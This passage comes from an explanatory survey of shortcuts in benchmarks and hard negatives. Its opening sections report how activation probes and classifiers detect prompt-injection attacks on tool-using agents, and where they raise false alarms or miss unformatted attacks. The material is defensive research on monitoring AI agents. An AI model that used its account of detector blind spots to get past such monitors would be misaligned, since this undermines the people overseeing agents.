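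Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with clean twins, taken from the same point in runs of the same task without an attack. They checked the match for four of the models by putting the planted text back into the clean runs, which reproduced the attacked prompt exactly in 85% to 89% of pairs. Against clean twins, the AUROC of the seven-number baseline fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. It stayed above 0.5 presumably because the attack still makes the text longer.

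A harmless look-alike keeps the planted block's formatting but replaces the attacker's request with an ordinary notice, such as a change to a meeting time. This tests whether a probe responds to the request or only to the formatting. Kale and Vishwanath also tested plain sentences that ask a human reader to do something harmless, and attacks without their usual formatting. In training, they used only the twins, the look-alikes, the unformatted attacks and the other moments from clean runs. The unformatted attacks were extra positives, added so that formatting alone would not predict the label.

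The table shows what the probes flagged at the default threshold, as medians over the six models. A good probe should flag only the attacks in the last row.

| Test case | Usual training, familiar applications | Matched negatives, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Matched negatives, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
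| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Some of the improvement comes from a change of classifier. Kale and Vishwanath replaced the usual probe with a logistic regression that penalises large weights more strongly. With the usual training data, the new classifier flagged 59% of clean twins in familiar applications and 95% of look-alikes. The change of data therefore accounts for the fall from 59% to 17% on clean twins and for nearly all the improvement on look-alikes. The usual AUROC would not have revealed any of this, because it was close to 1.00 for all three probes.

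### Which addition removes which shortcut

Kale and Vishwanath also added the new examples one kind at a time, while keeping the classifier and the layer it read the same.

| Training data, familiar applications | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% |
| Plus clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| Plus clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
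| Plus clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Clean twins remove most of the position shortcut because the same point in a conversation appears with both labels. Adding an equal number of clean moments from elsewhere helps much less. The twins barely reduce the formatting shortcut, since none of them contains a formatted block. Look-alikes, which do contain one, remove most of that shortcut. Look-alikes also reduce false alarms on twins, probably because they occur at the same positions as the attacks.

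For familiar applications, each model's training data had about 5,000 positives but only 111 to 139 distinct clean twins, because one clean moment serves as the twin of every attack on that task at that point. Collecting them requires only a few runs without attacks. They could save substantial checking time in a deployed system, where a slower and more expensive check would examine everything the probe flags. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, in familiar applications at the default threshold, the usual probe would flag 315,000 of every million tool outputs, while the probe with matched negatives would flag 74,000. At one second per check, this would reduce checking time from 88 hours to 21.

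The additions remove only the shortcuts they were built to remove. All the training look-alikes used one formatting style. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices in two other styles that attackers use, the new probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% after the usual training. AgentDojo also reuses the same attacker's account details throughout an application. Neither the twins nor the look-alikes contain those details, so a probe could use them to recognise attacks. That can't explain its success in new applications, where the details are different and the AUROC against clean twins was still 0.92.

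The improvement does not depend on reading a model's activations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a word-based classifier on the latest tool output, first with the usual data and then with their own. In familiar applications, its false-alarm rate on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4%.

### Weaker detection in new applications

In new applications, the probe trained with matched negatives missed many more of the unformatted attacks than the usual probe did, as the table of test cases shows. This is partly because its scores are generally lower in unfamiliar applications, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 catches fewer attacks. It was still better at ranking these attacks above their clean twins, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with the usual probe's 0.78.

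A monitor mainly needs to catch attacks that would succeed, and which probe catches more of them depends on how the operator sets the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath tried a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary tool outputs in the training applications. In new applications, the probe trained with matched negatives then caught a median of 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the usual probe caught 80%. When the threshold instead flagged 1% of ordinary outputs in the new application itself, the median fell to 74% for the probe with matched negatives and rose to 87% for the usual probe. That threshold is so strict that most clean twins fall below it for any probe, so training on them helps much less.

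The medians also hide large differences between models. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 5% of clean twins in new applications, matched negatives raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% for Gemma 4 31B. For the two Nemotron models, the share fell by 4 or 5 points.

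## How hard negatives fail

A team that makes its own hard negatives removes accidental differences between the classes, but its method can introduce new differences and wrong labels.

### Signs of how the negative was made

Some image-caption benchmarks test whether a model understands how the parts of a description fit together. The model has to choose between a picture's correct caption and a slightly altered one, which serves as a matched negative. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that many of the altered captions were implausible or ungrammatical. Simple programs had replaced, swapped or shuffled words, producing captions such as "olives and grapes inside a plate".

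To measure the effect, they tested two "blind" models that never saw the picture. One scored captions for plausibility and the other for grammar, and each chose the caption with the higher score. On 9 of 10 benchmark tasks, a blind model did better than all 17 tested versions of CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits a picture.

Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement benchmark, also called SugarCrepe. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible negatives, and people removed any that still described the picture correctly. Finally, the researchers balanced the scores of the blind models. For each pair of captions and each blind model $M$, they calculated

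$$g = M(\text{correct caption}) - M(\text{altered caption})$$

They grouped pairs with similar gaps and matched each group with the group that had the opposite gaps. If 300 pairs had gaps near +0.4 and +0.2, and 100 pairs had gaps near −0.4 and −0.2, they kept 100 from each group. Choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption is then right only about half the time.

The procedure balances those two scores but not others, such as length. In 2,754 of SugarCrepe's 7,512 examples, ChatGPT made the negative by adding something to the caption. If this always made the caption longer, a rule that chose the shorter caption would get all of these right and, by guessing on the rest, score about 68% overall. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 such benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, and found biases in most of them. Rules that ignored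 the image and used caption length or a language model's probabilities did about as well as CLIP.

Generated negatives can also spoil training. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained search models on four datasets using either hard negatives found in the document collection or negatives generated by a language model. They measured nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The models scored 55.9 to 77.2 with found negatives but only 0.0 to 6.8 with generated ones. Mixing the two gave worse results than found negatives alone on three of the four datasets.

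Early in training on the mixture, each written negative contributed slightly more to the learning signal than each found one. By the end, each written negative contributed less than 1% as much. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model had learned to recognise the written negatives by their style. But many of them were vague or off topic, which would also make them easy to reject, so the drop in their contribution alone does not prove that style was the cause.

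One remedy is to pass both classes through the same rewriter so that the rewriter's style cannot predict the label. *PIDS-Bench* paraphrases all the harmless prompts in its main corpus but only some of the attacks, so a detector could still gain by recognising the paraphraser. Paraphrasing can also make the inherited labels wrong. A language model that paraphrases "Antibiotics cure influenza" might correct the claim, for example, so someone has to check the rewritten texts.

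### Training on pairs built like the benchmark's

A model can also learn the procedure that produced a benchmark without seeing its test items. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* using MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which a search model is given a mathematics problem and has to find another statement of the same problem among 117,088 documents. For each problem, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the correct document and three near-misses, which are small edits that change the problem. The benchmark has easy, medium and hard versions, which differ in how heavily Gemini disguised the correct document.

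Habibullah and colleagues trained copies of one small search model on different sets of examples:

- The algebra set contains no text by a language model. A computer algebra system edited the formulas in each problem, proved that the positives were equivalent to the original, and found counterexamples for the negatives.
- The benchmark-prompt set uses the benchmark's published prompt, but a different language model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the positives and near-misses.
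- The unrelated-prompt set combines positives that Qwen3 32B wrote under a prompt unrelated to the benchmark with negatives from the algebra set.

The first two sets had the same source problems, number of rows and training settings. To test whether any gains were real, the researchers also collected competition problems that had been printed more than once, either in the same language or in two. The table shows how often each model ranked a correct document first.

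| Test | Untrained model | Algebra set | Unrelated prompt | Benchmark's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathNet-Retrieve, easy | 8.3% | 17.1% | 46.9% | 62.4% |
| MathNet-Retrieve, hard | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| Real duplicates, two languages | 84.7% | 56.5% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
| Real duplicates, one language | 62.4% | 51.3% | 39.2% | 46.3% |

On the easy version, the benchmark-prompt set beat the algebra set by 45 points. On real duplicates, its lead fell to about 10 points across languages and disappeared within one language, and the untrained model did better than both. Better training data should have helped there too, so it can't be the only reason for the 45-point lead.

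The unrelated prompt accounts for 30 of the 45 points, so much of the gain came from training on text written by a language model, whatever the prompt. Rewording alone does not explain this, because machine-translating the positives into another language and back produced a gain of less than 2 points. The other 15 points required the benchmark's own prompt. About a third of the rows in both main training sets were based on benchmark queries, but Habibullah and colleagues estimate that this leak explains only about one point of the gap.

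The tests on real duplicates have weaknesses too. All the training was in English, which may have damaged the model's ability to match problems across languages. The one-language test avoids this, but with only 125 queries it can't reliably detect differences much smaller than 12 points.

Adding hard negatives sometimes moved the benchmark score and real performance in opposite directions. A model trained on the unrelated-prompt positives without any negatives found 93.8% of the cross-language duplicates but scored almost zero on the hard version. Adding the algebra set's negatives raised the hard score to 10.3% but lowered the score on cross-language duplicates to 78.0%. A team choosing between these two models by hard score would pick the one worse at finding real duplicates.

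Training on pairs that imitate a benchmark's construction can also teach a model the task itself. Habibullah and colleagues reconstructed the procedure behind MELD, another mathematics benchmark, and trained a model on pairs made that way. The model's MELD score rose by 27 points, and it found 90.7% of the cross-language duplicates, more than the untrained model did.

Discarding easy items can't remove a signature left by the writing procedure, because the procedure affects every item. Habibullah and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a subset that no language model has written or altered and reporting scores on it separately. A model that does much better on the generated part than on this subset may have learned how the benchmark was built.

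### Negatives that are really positives

Search researchers often collect hard negatives by taking the top results for a query and treating those without a "relevant" label as irrelevant. But nobody has labelled most documents in a large collection, and unlabelled relevant documents are most likely to be among the top results. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) cites an estimate from RocketQA, an earlier search system, that 70% of top-ranked unlabelled passages were relevant. As a search model improves, its top results contain more relevant documents, so this problem can grow as the negatives get harder.

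Mislabelled negatives also distort evaluation. Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, used six models to search SVO-Probes, a collection of pictures and captions, for matches to 100 captions and 100 pictures. The top result was correct for only 6% to 21% of the queries according to the benchmark's labels, depending on the model and the direction of the search, but for 54% to 90% according to human judges. Most of the apparent errors were therefore correct answers that the benchmark had not labelled as correct.

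Mislabeled negatives also distort the false-positive rate. Suppose 5% of the examples labeled negative are positive, and a detector catches 90% of positives. Even if it never flags a true negative, its measured false-positive rate will be 4.5%. A detector that catches only 50% of positives, and also never flags a true negative, would have a lower measured rate of 2.5%.

Generated negatives need checking too. In SugarCrepe, changing "child" to "girl" may leave a caption true. People can catch such errors, but checking every item is expensive, so *PIDS-Bench* audited a sample of 200 from its set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One annotator confirmed 197 as harmless, and a second, who had not seen the first's answers, agreed on 199 of the 200. So few labeling errors cannot explain false-positive rates of 30% or more on the same set.

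A slower, more accurate model can filter suspected positives out of the training negatives. Wischounig and colleagues report that the search system ANCE scored 0.330 on a standard benchmark, while RocketQA, which filters its negatives this way, scored 0.370. The score is the average reciprocal rank of the first relevant result. Because these are two different systems, filtering may not explain the whole difference. A filter can also remove genuine hard negatives, since it is most likely to misclassify those as positives.

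### Hardness depends on the model that chose the negatives

Negatives that are hard for one model may not be hard for another. Beňová and colleagues measured this by keeping each query and its correct answers the same and varying the negatives, which were random items, the benchmark's handcrafted negatives, or wrong answers that people had found among the models' top ten results. The table shows how often CLIP scored the best correct answer above a negative.

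| Source of SVO-Probes negatives | Searching for pictures | Searching for captions |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Handcrafted by the benchmark's builders | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Errors retrieved only by other models | 77.4% | 76.8% |
| Errors retrieved by CLIP itself | 23.3% | 19.4% |

CLIP did badly on its own errors because it had already ranked them near the top. Torralba and Efros acknowledged this bias against the algorithm used to select the negatives.

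Other models' errors are a fairer test, and they were harder than the handcrafted negatives for all six models. This comparison probably understates the difference, because any correct answer in a model's top ten automatically outranks the errors that only other models retrieved, which are outside that top ten. For queries with no correct answer in the top ten, the correct answer outranked handcrafted negatives 79% to 91% of the time and other models' errors only 63% to 74% of the time.

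The order was reversed on SugarCrepe, where the handcrafted negatives were harder than other models' retrieval errors. The researchers relied on a language model to judge which results were wrong, after checking its judgments against a person's on a subset. A team therefore can't know whether handcrafted or retrieved negatives will be harder without measuring both.

Adversarial filtering shows how negatives that are hard for one model can become easy for a newer one. Zellers and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 for SWAG, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description. They used a language model to write many wrong endings, trained classifiers to spot them, replaced the ones the classifiers easily detected, and repeated the process. Within months, the newly released BERT came close to human accuracy on SWAG.

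For HellaSwag (2019), Zellers and colleagues repeated the process with BERT as the classifier. People still answered over 95% of the questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 48%. A later method, AFLite, filters whole examples without retraining a model in every round, so it takes less computation. But any such method can remove only the patterns that its classifiers detect.

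### Sensitivity to any change

In training data made by minimal edits, a small change to the wording usually changes the label, so a model can learn that any change matters, even one that keeps the meaning. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by adding "hard positives", reworded captions that still match the picture. For a picture of brown grass, "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive. The table gives the scores of three versions of CLIP on this example.

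| Caption | Original CLIP | Trained with hard negatives | Trained with hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown grass | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

The original model scores the wrong caption, "blue grass", above a correct one, "brown grass". Training with hard negatives corrects this but leaves "chestnut grass", which is also correct, with the lowest score of the three. Only the model trained with both kinds of caption scores both correct captions above the wrong one.

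Kamath and colleagues built a test of this kind with 56,191 pictures. A model passes an item only if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one. People scored 99%. According to the paper's abstract, the original CLIP's performance fell by 12.9% compared with a test without hard positives, and the performance of models trained with hard negatives fell by up to 38.7%. Some fall is inevitable because the new test is stricter, and random guessing would drop from 50% to 33%. The larger falls after hard-negative training are therefore better evidence of oversensitivity than the original model's fall.

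Adding 591,753 hard positives to the training data reduced the problem while keeping most of the improvement on existing benchmarks. But the added examples helped only with their own kind of rewording, so those with reordered phrases did not help with synonyms, or vice versa. For the health detector, a matched positive for "Antibiotics cure influenza" might be "Antibiotics cure the flu", which changes the name of the disease but keeps the claim false.

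### Features that the edits leave alone

Minimal edits can also hide useful evidence. Suppose the health team makes every negative by replacing the disease in a false claim so that the claim becomes true. If 60% of the false claims promise a guaranteed cure, 60% of the edited ones will too. The weight of that promise in the naive Bayes classifier described earlier then falls from 1.79 to $\ln(0.60/0.60) = 0$, so the classifier no longer uses a real cue of falsehood.

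In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2022), Joshi and He found that counterfactually augmented data can help a model learn the features that editors change but prevent it from learning other reliable features. It can even strengthen existing shortcuts. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already found that adding edited examples to SNLI did not improve generalisation compared with the same amount of ordinary data, and in some tests made models less robust.

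Other studies have found that hard negatives help, including those with edited headlines and clean twins described above. But these studies tested mainly for the shortcuts their negatives had removed, so their results do not contradict the finding that models can miss features the editors did not change.

*PIDS-Bench* shows how narrow the benefit can be. It added 419 harmless prompts containing security-related language to the training data of two prompt-injection detectors, then tested the detectors on two sets of harmless prompts. People had written one set specifically to resemble attacks, and the other contained the security-related prompts from public collections mentioned earlier.

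| Detector | Written set, before | Written set, after | Public set, before | Public set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

False alarms almost disappeared on the written set, which resembled the new training examples, but DeBERTa's rate hardly changed on the public set. DistilBERT's rate there fell by 7 points, but the drop varied too much between training runs to be conclusive. Using between 100 and 419 extra examples made no consistent difference on the public set, so more examples of the same kind would probably not help. The builders did not test training examples that resembled the public prompts.

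Instruction-like phrasing, such as "act as a...", appears to have caused some of the remaining false alarms. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with such phrasing and 24.7% of the others. This suggests that a team should look at the wording of the false alarms before choosing more negatives.

### Why a hard set does not represent traffic

A hard set's false-positive rate predicts users' false alarms only when combined with the share of such cases in their traffic, as the mixture formula above implies. Before the extra training, DeBERTa's false-positive rate was 1.2% on the ordinary harmless prompts in *PIDS-Bench* and 31.4% on the public set. If prompts like those in the public set made up 1% of harmless traffic and the rest resembled the ordinary prompts, the overall rate would be about 1.5%. At a security company where they made up 20%, it would be about 7.3%.

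A detector's flags are also less reliable when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* uses the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts to calculate that 89% of DeBERTa's flags would be correct if one prompt in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in a thousand were. More hard negatives among the harmless prompts would lower both figures.

Even the choice of detector can depend on the mix of hard negatives. The table shows four detectors that the benchmark's builders tested without retraining.

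| Detector | Public set flagged | Written set flagged | Both sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 8.3% | 41.0% | 21.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 23.7% | 9.7% | 18.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% | 80.4% |

ProtectAI's combined rate is slightly worse than Llama Guard's only because the written set makes up 41% of the prompts. On the public set, ProtectAI flagged about a third as many harmless prompts as Llama Guard did. It caught 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test, compared with 42.0% for Llama Guard. Reporting separate rates for ordinary prompts and each hard set prevents the mix of prompts from affecting the comparison.

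## Checking a benchmark: which baselines to run and how to read them

A team can use the audit below to look for these faults before it releases a benchmark or relies on someone else's. The easiest checks come first. Steps 1 to 3 require only the texts and their labels, and step 4 also requires a record of each text's source. Steps 5 and 7 require the detector, and step 6 requires people to read a sample of negatives.

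| Step | Input | Output | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Length and formatting | Counts of characters, line breaks, punctuation and so on | AUROC for all features together and for each alone | A high score means a detector could do well without using the words |
| 2. Bag of words | Word counts | AUROC and the most heavily weighted words | A high score means vocabulary separates the classes, and the word list suggests why |
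| 3. One part of the input | For example, the claim without the passage | AUROC | A high score means a detector could do well without comparing the parts |
| 4. Source classifier | The texts, with their sources as labels | Accuracy at naming the source, and each source's share of positives | If the sources are recognisable and their shares of positives differ, the source helps to predict the label |
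| 5. Two harmless corpora | The detector's scores on two collections of negatives | AUROC for telling the collections apart | A score far from 0.5 means the detector responds to something other than the target property |
| 6. Coded sample | A random sample of negatives, which two people classify separately | The share that are matched negatives, with a confidence interval | A low share means the benchmark hardly tests the difficult cases |
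| 7. Matched negatives | The detector's verdicts on the original negatives and on matched ones | Two false-positive rates | The gap shows how far the original rate understates false alarms on difficult cases |

The classifiers in steps 1 to 4 should never score texts they trained on. Cross-validation ensures this, but near-copies and texts by the same author should stay in the same fold.

### What each step adds

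Steps 1 and 2 are both needed because each uses evidence that the other discards. On the CHEAT abstracts, the four formatting features that Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested barely beat guessing, but a classifier on weighted word counts had a macro-F1 of 0.992. On M4's arXiv abstracts, word counts gave a macro-F1 of 0.917, while the 27 surface features gave 0.995, because word counts leave out the line breaks. Testing features separately helps to find the cause. For example, length alone had an AUROC of 0.503 on SemEval-2024's arXiv abstracts but 0.780 on M4's peer reviews.

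For step 3, the team should train a classifier instead of only prompting an existing model. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed the difference in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, using benchmarks that ask about pictures and videos. They gave a language model only the questions and answer options, and measured the average probability it assigned to the right option. Without training, it scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two benchmarks looked equally sound. They then trained it on four fifths of each test set and scored it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had scored every question. The score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. VSI-Bench generates its questions from templates, and the answers follow patterns. For instance, in questions about the order in which objects appear, some objects tend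 to occupy particular positions.

By contrast, even without the pictures, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark that requires a lot of knowledge. But training the smaller model on MMMU's other questions changed its score by less than a point, so GPT-4o's score probably came from what it already knew. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, flags shortcuts by a majority vote of three language models that answer without the question. This vote depends on what the models already know, so it can miss patterns peculiar to one benchmark.

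If the property concerns both a text and a model, as in membership inference, the baseline leaves out the model, as the blind classifiers described earlier do.

A high score in step 4 isn't a fault by itself, because recognising the source doesn't help predict the label if every source has the same proportion of positives. If the proportions differ, leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can estimate how much worse the detector does on an unfamiliar source.

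Step 5 tests a detector on negatives alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested two probes for harmful prompts this way. The probe on an early model layer separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two harmless corpora with an AUROC of 0.866. The probe must therefore respond strongly to something other than harmfulness. Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector, although the corpora might also differ in style or length.

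A detector can respond to the corpus a prompt comes from as well as to harm. The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.933 for detecting harm and 0.792 for telling the two harmless corpora apart. This makes it hard to choose a threshold. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one to flag 1% of general instructions, but it flagged 26% of the benign prompts in their benchmark.

The sample in step 6 has to be fairly large. Singh and colleagues report one matched argument among the 30 negatives sampled from CoCoLoFa in their study of fallacy benchmarks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 17% for the share of matched arguments. When that share is low, as in the health example, the usual false-positive rate can obscure the result of step 7.

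### A strong baseline shows that a shortcut is available

High scores in steps 1 to 3 are evidence about the data. To find out whether a particular detector uses the shortcut, a tester has to change the input. The detector's verdict should stay the same when the tester changes the cue but keeps the label, as format counterfactuals do, and it should change when the tester keeps the cue but changes the label.

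Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, where it was 91% accurate with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then took examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had classified correctly, and rewrote the premises to change the labels while keeping the hypotheses, and so the cues, the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise put the girl in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise put her on an ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

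A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old label and be wrong. RoBERTa was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples, so it must have used the premises. Its accuracy was highest (90%) when the label changed from contradiction to entailment and lowest (42%) when it changed from neutral to entailment. The word-based model was right on 16%, partly because the researchers had selected examples that it tended to get right before the edit.

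Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a baseline scoring well on only part of the input is a warning that a model may ignore the rest, but doesn't prove it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and found that some models do rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data. A team therefore has to test whether its own detector does.

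A surface baseline can help the team decide where to test first. Across Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten sets, formatting tended to reverse a larger share of the HC3 detector's correct decisions on sets where the 27 surface features scored higher (rank correlation 0.94). But the surface score did not predict how much accuracy detectors trained on each set would lose on other benchmarks (correlation −0.16). Ten sets are too few for precise estimates, and six of them come from one family of resources.

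### A weak baseline does not show that the data are clean

A baseline can fail because it doesn't use the part of the input that contains the shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two versions of SNLI to demonstrate this. In one, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can only guess, but a model with access to the premise can copy the label from it.

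A premise-only baseline would expose that shortcut, so in the other version Feng and colleagues split the clue between the two sentences. They added the code word A, C or E to each premise and B, D or F to each hypothesis, so that the combination determines the label.

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
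| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with each label, so neither word alone helps predict the label, but a model that uses both can always find the label without understanding either sentence. A linear bag-of-words classifier can't learn the whole table even from both sentences, because it gives each word its own weight and adds the weights. If the nine combinations of code words were the entire dataset, steps 1 to 3 could miss a shortcut that a neural network could learn perfectly.

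Feng and colleagues also looked for shortcuts of this kind in the real SNLI. Their BERT-based hypothesis-only classifier was 70.1% accurate, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the first classifier got wrong. They call this an artifact because the extra word seems useless to people. In one example, "camera" helped the classifier decide that a hypothesis about a crying boy contradicted the premise, probably because people in captions often smile at cameras. But the noun is sometimes legitimate evidence, which may explain some of the gain. In another of their examples, the noun is "train", from a premise about a toy train, and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys.

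A baseline can also fail because it is too simple or has too little training data, so its score is only a lower bound on what a stronger model could learn from the same features. Brown and colleagues note this about their own method.

### Matching scores do not show matching methods

Suppose a bag-of-words classifier and an expensive detector are both 90% accurate on 1,000 texts. They might misclassify the same 100 texts or entirely different ones, so the team needs to compare their predictions on each text to find out.

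| Errors in common | Texts that only one classifies correctly | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 0 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.89 |

If the errors were unrelated, we would expect the two classifiers to share ten, since each is wrong on a tenth of the texts. If they share ninety, the detector may be using the same shortcut as the word count. Researchers who combine classifiers have long used statistics on shared errors to check whether the classifiers fail on different inputs.

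Detectors can also share errors for reasons other than a shortcut. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that any two detectors' results will correlate because some texts are harder than others. Wrong labels also make results correlate, because two good detectors will both disagree with them. The team should therefore look separately at texts where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong label. On the health benchmark, these are the true health claims and the false claims without a health word.

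Comparing types of error doesn't show whether two classifiers fail on the same examples. When Singh and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier misclassified a fallacy, it chose "none" rather than another fallacy 76.9% of the time. A word-count baseline did so 97.1% of the time. Both had trouble recognising that a fallacy was present, but they may have missed different ones.

### Measuring how much a feature set reveals

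Accuracy is hard to compare between benchmarks with different numbers or proportions of labels. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, instead measure how much a set of features reduces a classifier's uncertainty about the label. They build on a definition by Xu and colleagues (2019).

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of classifiers, such as every classifier that fine-tuning BERT could produce. A researcher trains one member of the family on the inputs $X$ and another on empty inputs, from which it can learn only how common each label is. For each held-out example, the researcher takes the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label and calculates $-\log_2$ of it. The averages are $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ for the classifier with inputs and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ for the one without. The V-usable information is the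 difference, in bits:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

With two equally common labels, the maximum usable information is 1 bit. The amount depends on the classifier family, because a feature can contain information that a given classifier can't use. For example, encrypting a text preserves its information, but BERT can't use it.

Take the health benchmark with 2% true health claims among its negatives. The health word occurs in 49.4% of all texts, and 96.1% of those are positive, which leaves 0.238 bits of uncertainty. Of the texts without the word, 4.9% are positive, which leaves 0.284 bits. The health word's V-usable information, for any classifier that can learn these two percentages, is therefore

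$$1 - (0.494 \times 0.238 + 0.506 \times 0.284) = 0.74 \text{ bits}$$

The same calculation gives 0.21 bits for the promise of a guaranteed cure. With matched negatives, the health word falls to 0 bits and the promise stays at 0.21.

A team can also ask what a detector's input adds to the surface features $B$. The conditional version of the measure compares a classifier trained on $B$ alone with one trained on both:

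$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X)$$

On the original health benchmark, the promise adds only about 0.04 bits to the health word if the two are independent within each class.

Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the measure to a dataset of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text contained 0.724 bits of information that BERT could use. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds of the original amount.

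### Which cues are legitimate

That result alone does not mean the dataset is flawed. Slurs are part of what makes many posts hateful, so a detector should use them. A cue is sound if it would still predict the label after a change of source, author or format that could happen in use. Some slurs fail this test when the author changes, because members of the group concerned use variants of them among themselves. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that such variants, common in African-American English, indicated the label "offensive" in this dataset. A detector that learned this could penalise people for their dialect.

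Line breaks are an unreliable cue for machine-written text, since pasting an abstract into a web form can remove them. Reformatting doesn't change average word length, but that cue might stop working when the author changes, such as with a newer model or an instruction to use short words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy acknowledge that a stylistic signal of machine writing in one setting can indicate human writing in another. A team should therefore test the cue on texts from a generator that it left out of training.

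A model can also succeed legitimately with only part of the input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the questions right on ARC, a school science test. The researchers then read the written reasoning of three high-scoring models. The models sometimes relied on shallow tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but more often recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly.

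This is good evidence that the models often used relevant knowledge, though their written reasoning may not reflect how they chose their answers, and they may have seen some of the questions in training. A benchmark meant to test whether a detector compares a claim with a passage still has a problem if the detector can answer correctly from the claim alone, however cleverly it does so.

A team that finds an illegitimate cue can sometimes rewrite the affected items. One of Balepur and colleagues' questions asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, a car engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer got the item right without the question.

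Deleting items is quicker, but any deletion changes the benchmark, so the team should compare the result with that of deleting the same number of items at random. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench using rules based on answer patterns. This raised one fine-tuned model's advantage from seeing the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random deletion left it at 12.4 on average. The rules also removed 85.7% of one type of question but only 2.3% of an easier version, so they released the remaining items as a separate benchmark.

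### Reporting the audit

Official frameworks leave the choice of checks largely to the evaluator. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) find that the European Union's AI Act, the American NIST risk-management framework and the Chinese standard GB/T 45654 all call for documented evidence of evaluation, but none requires a particular academic benchmark.

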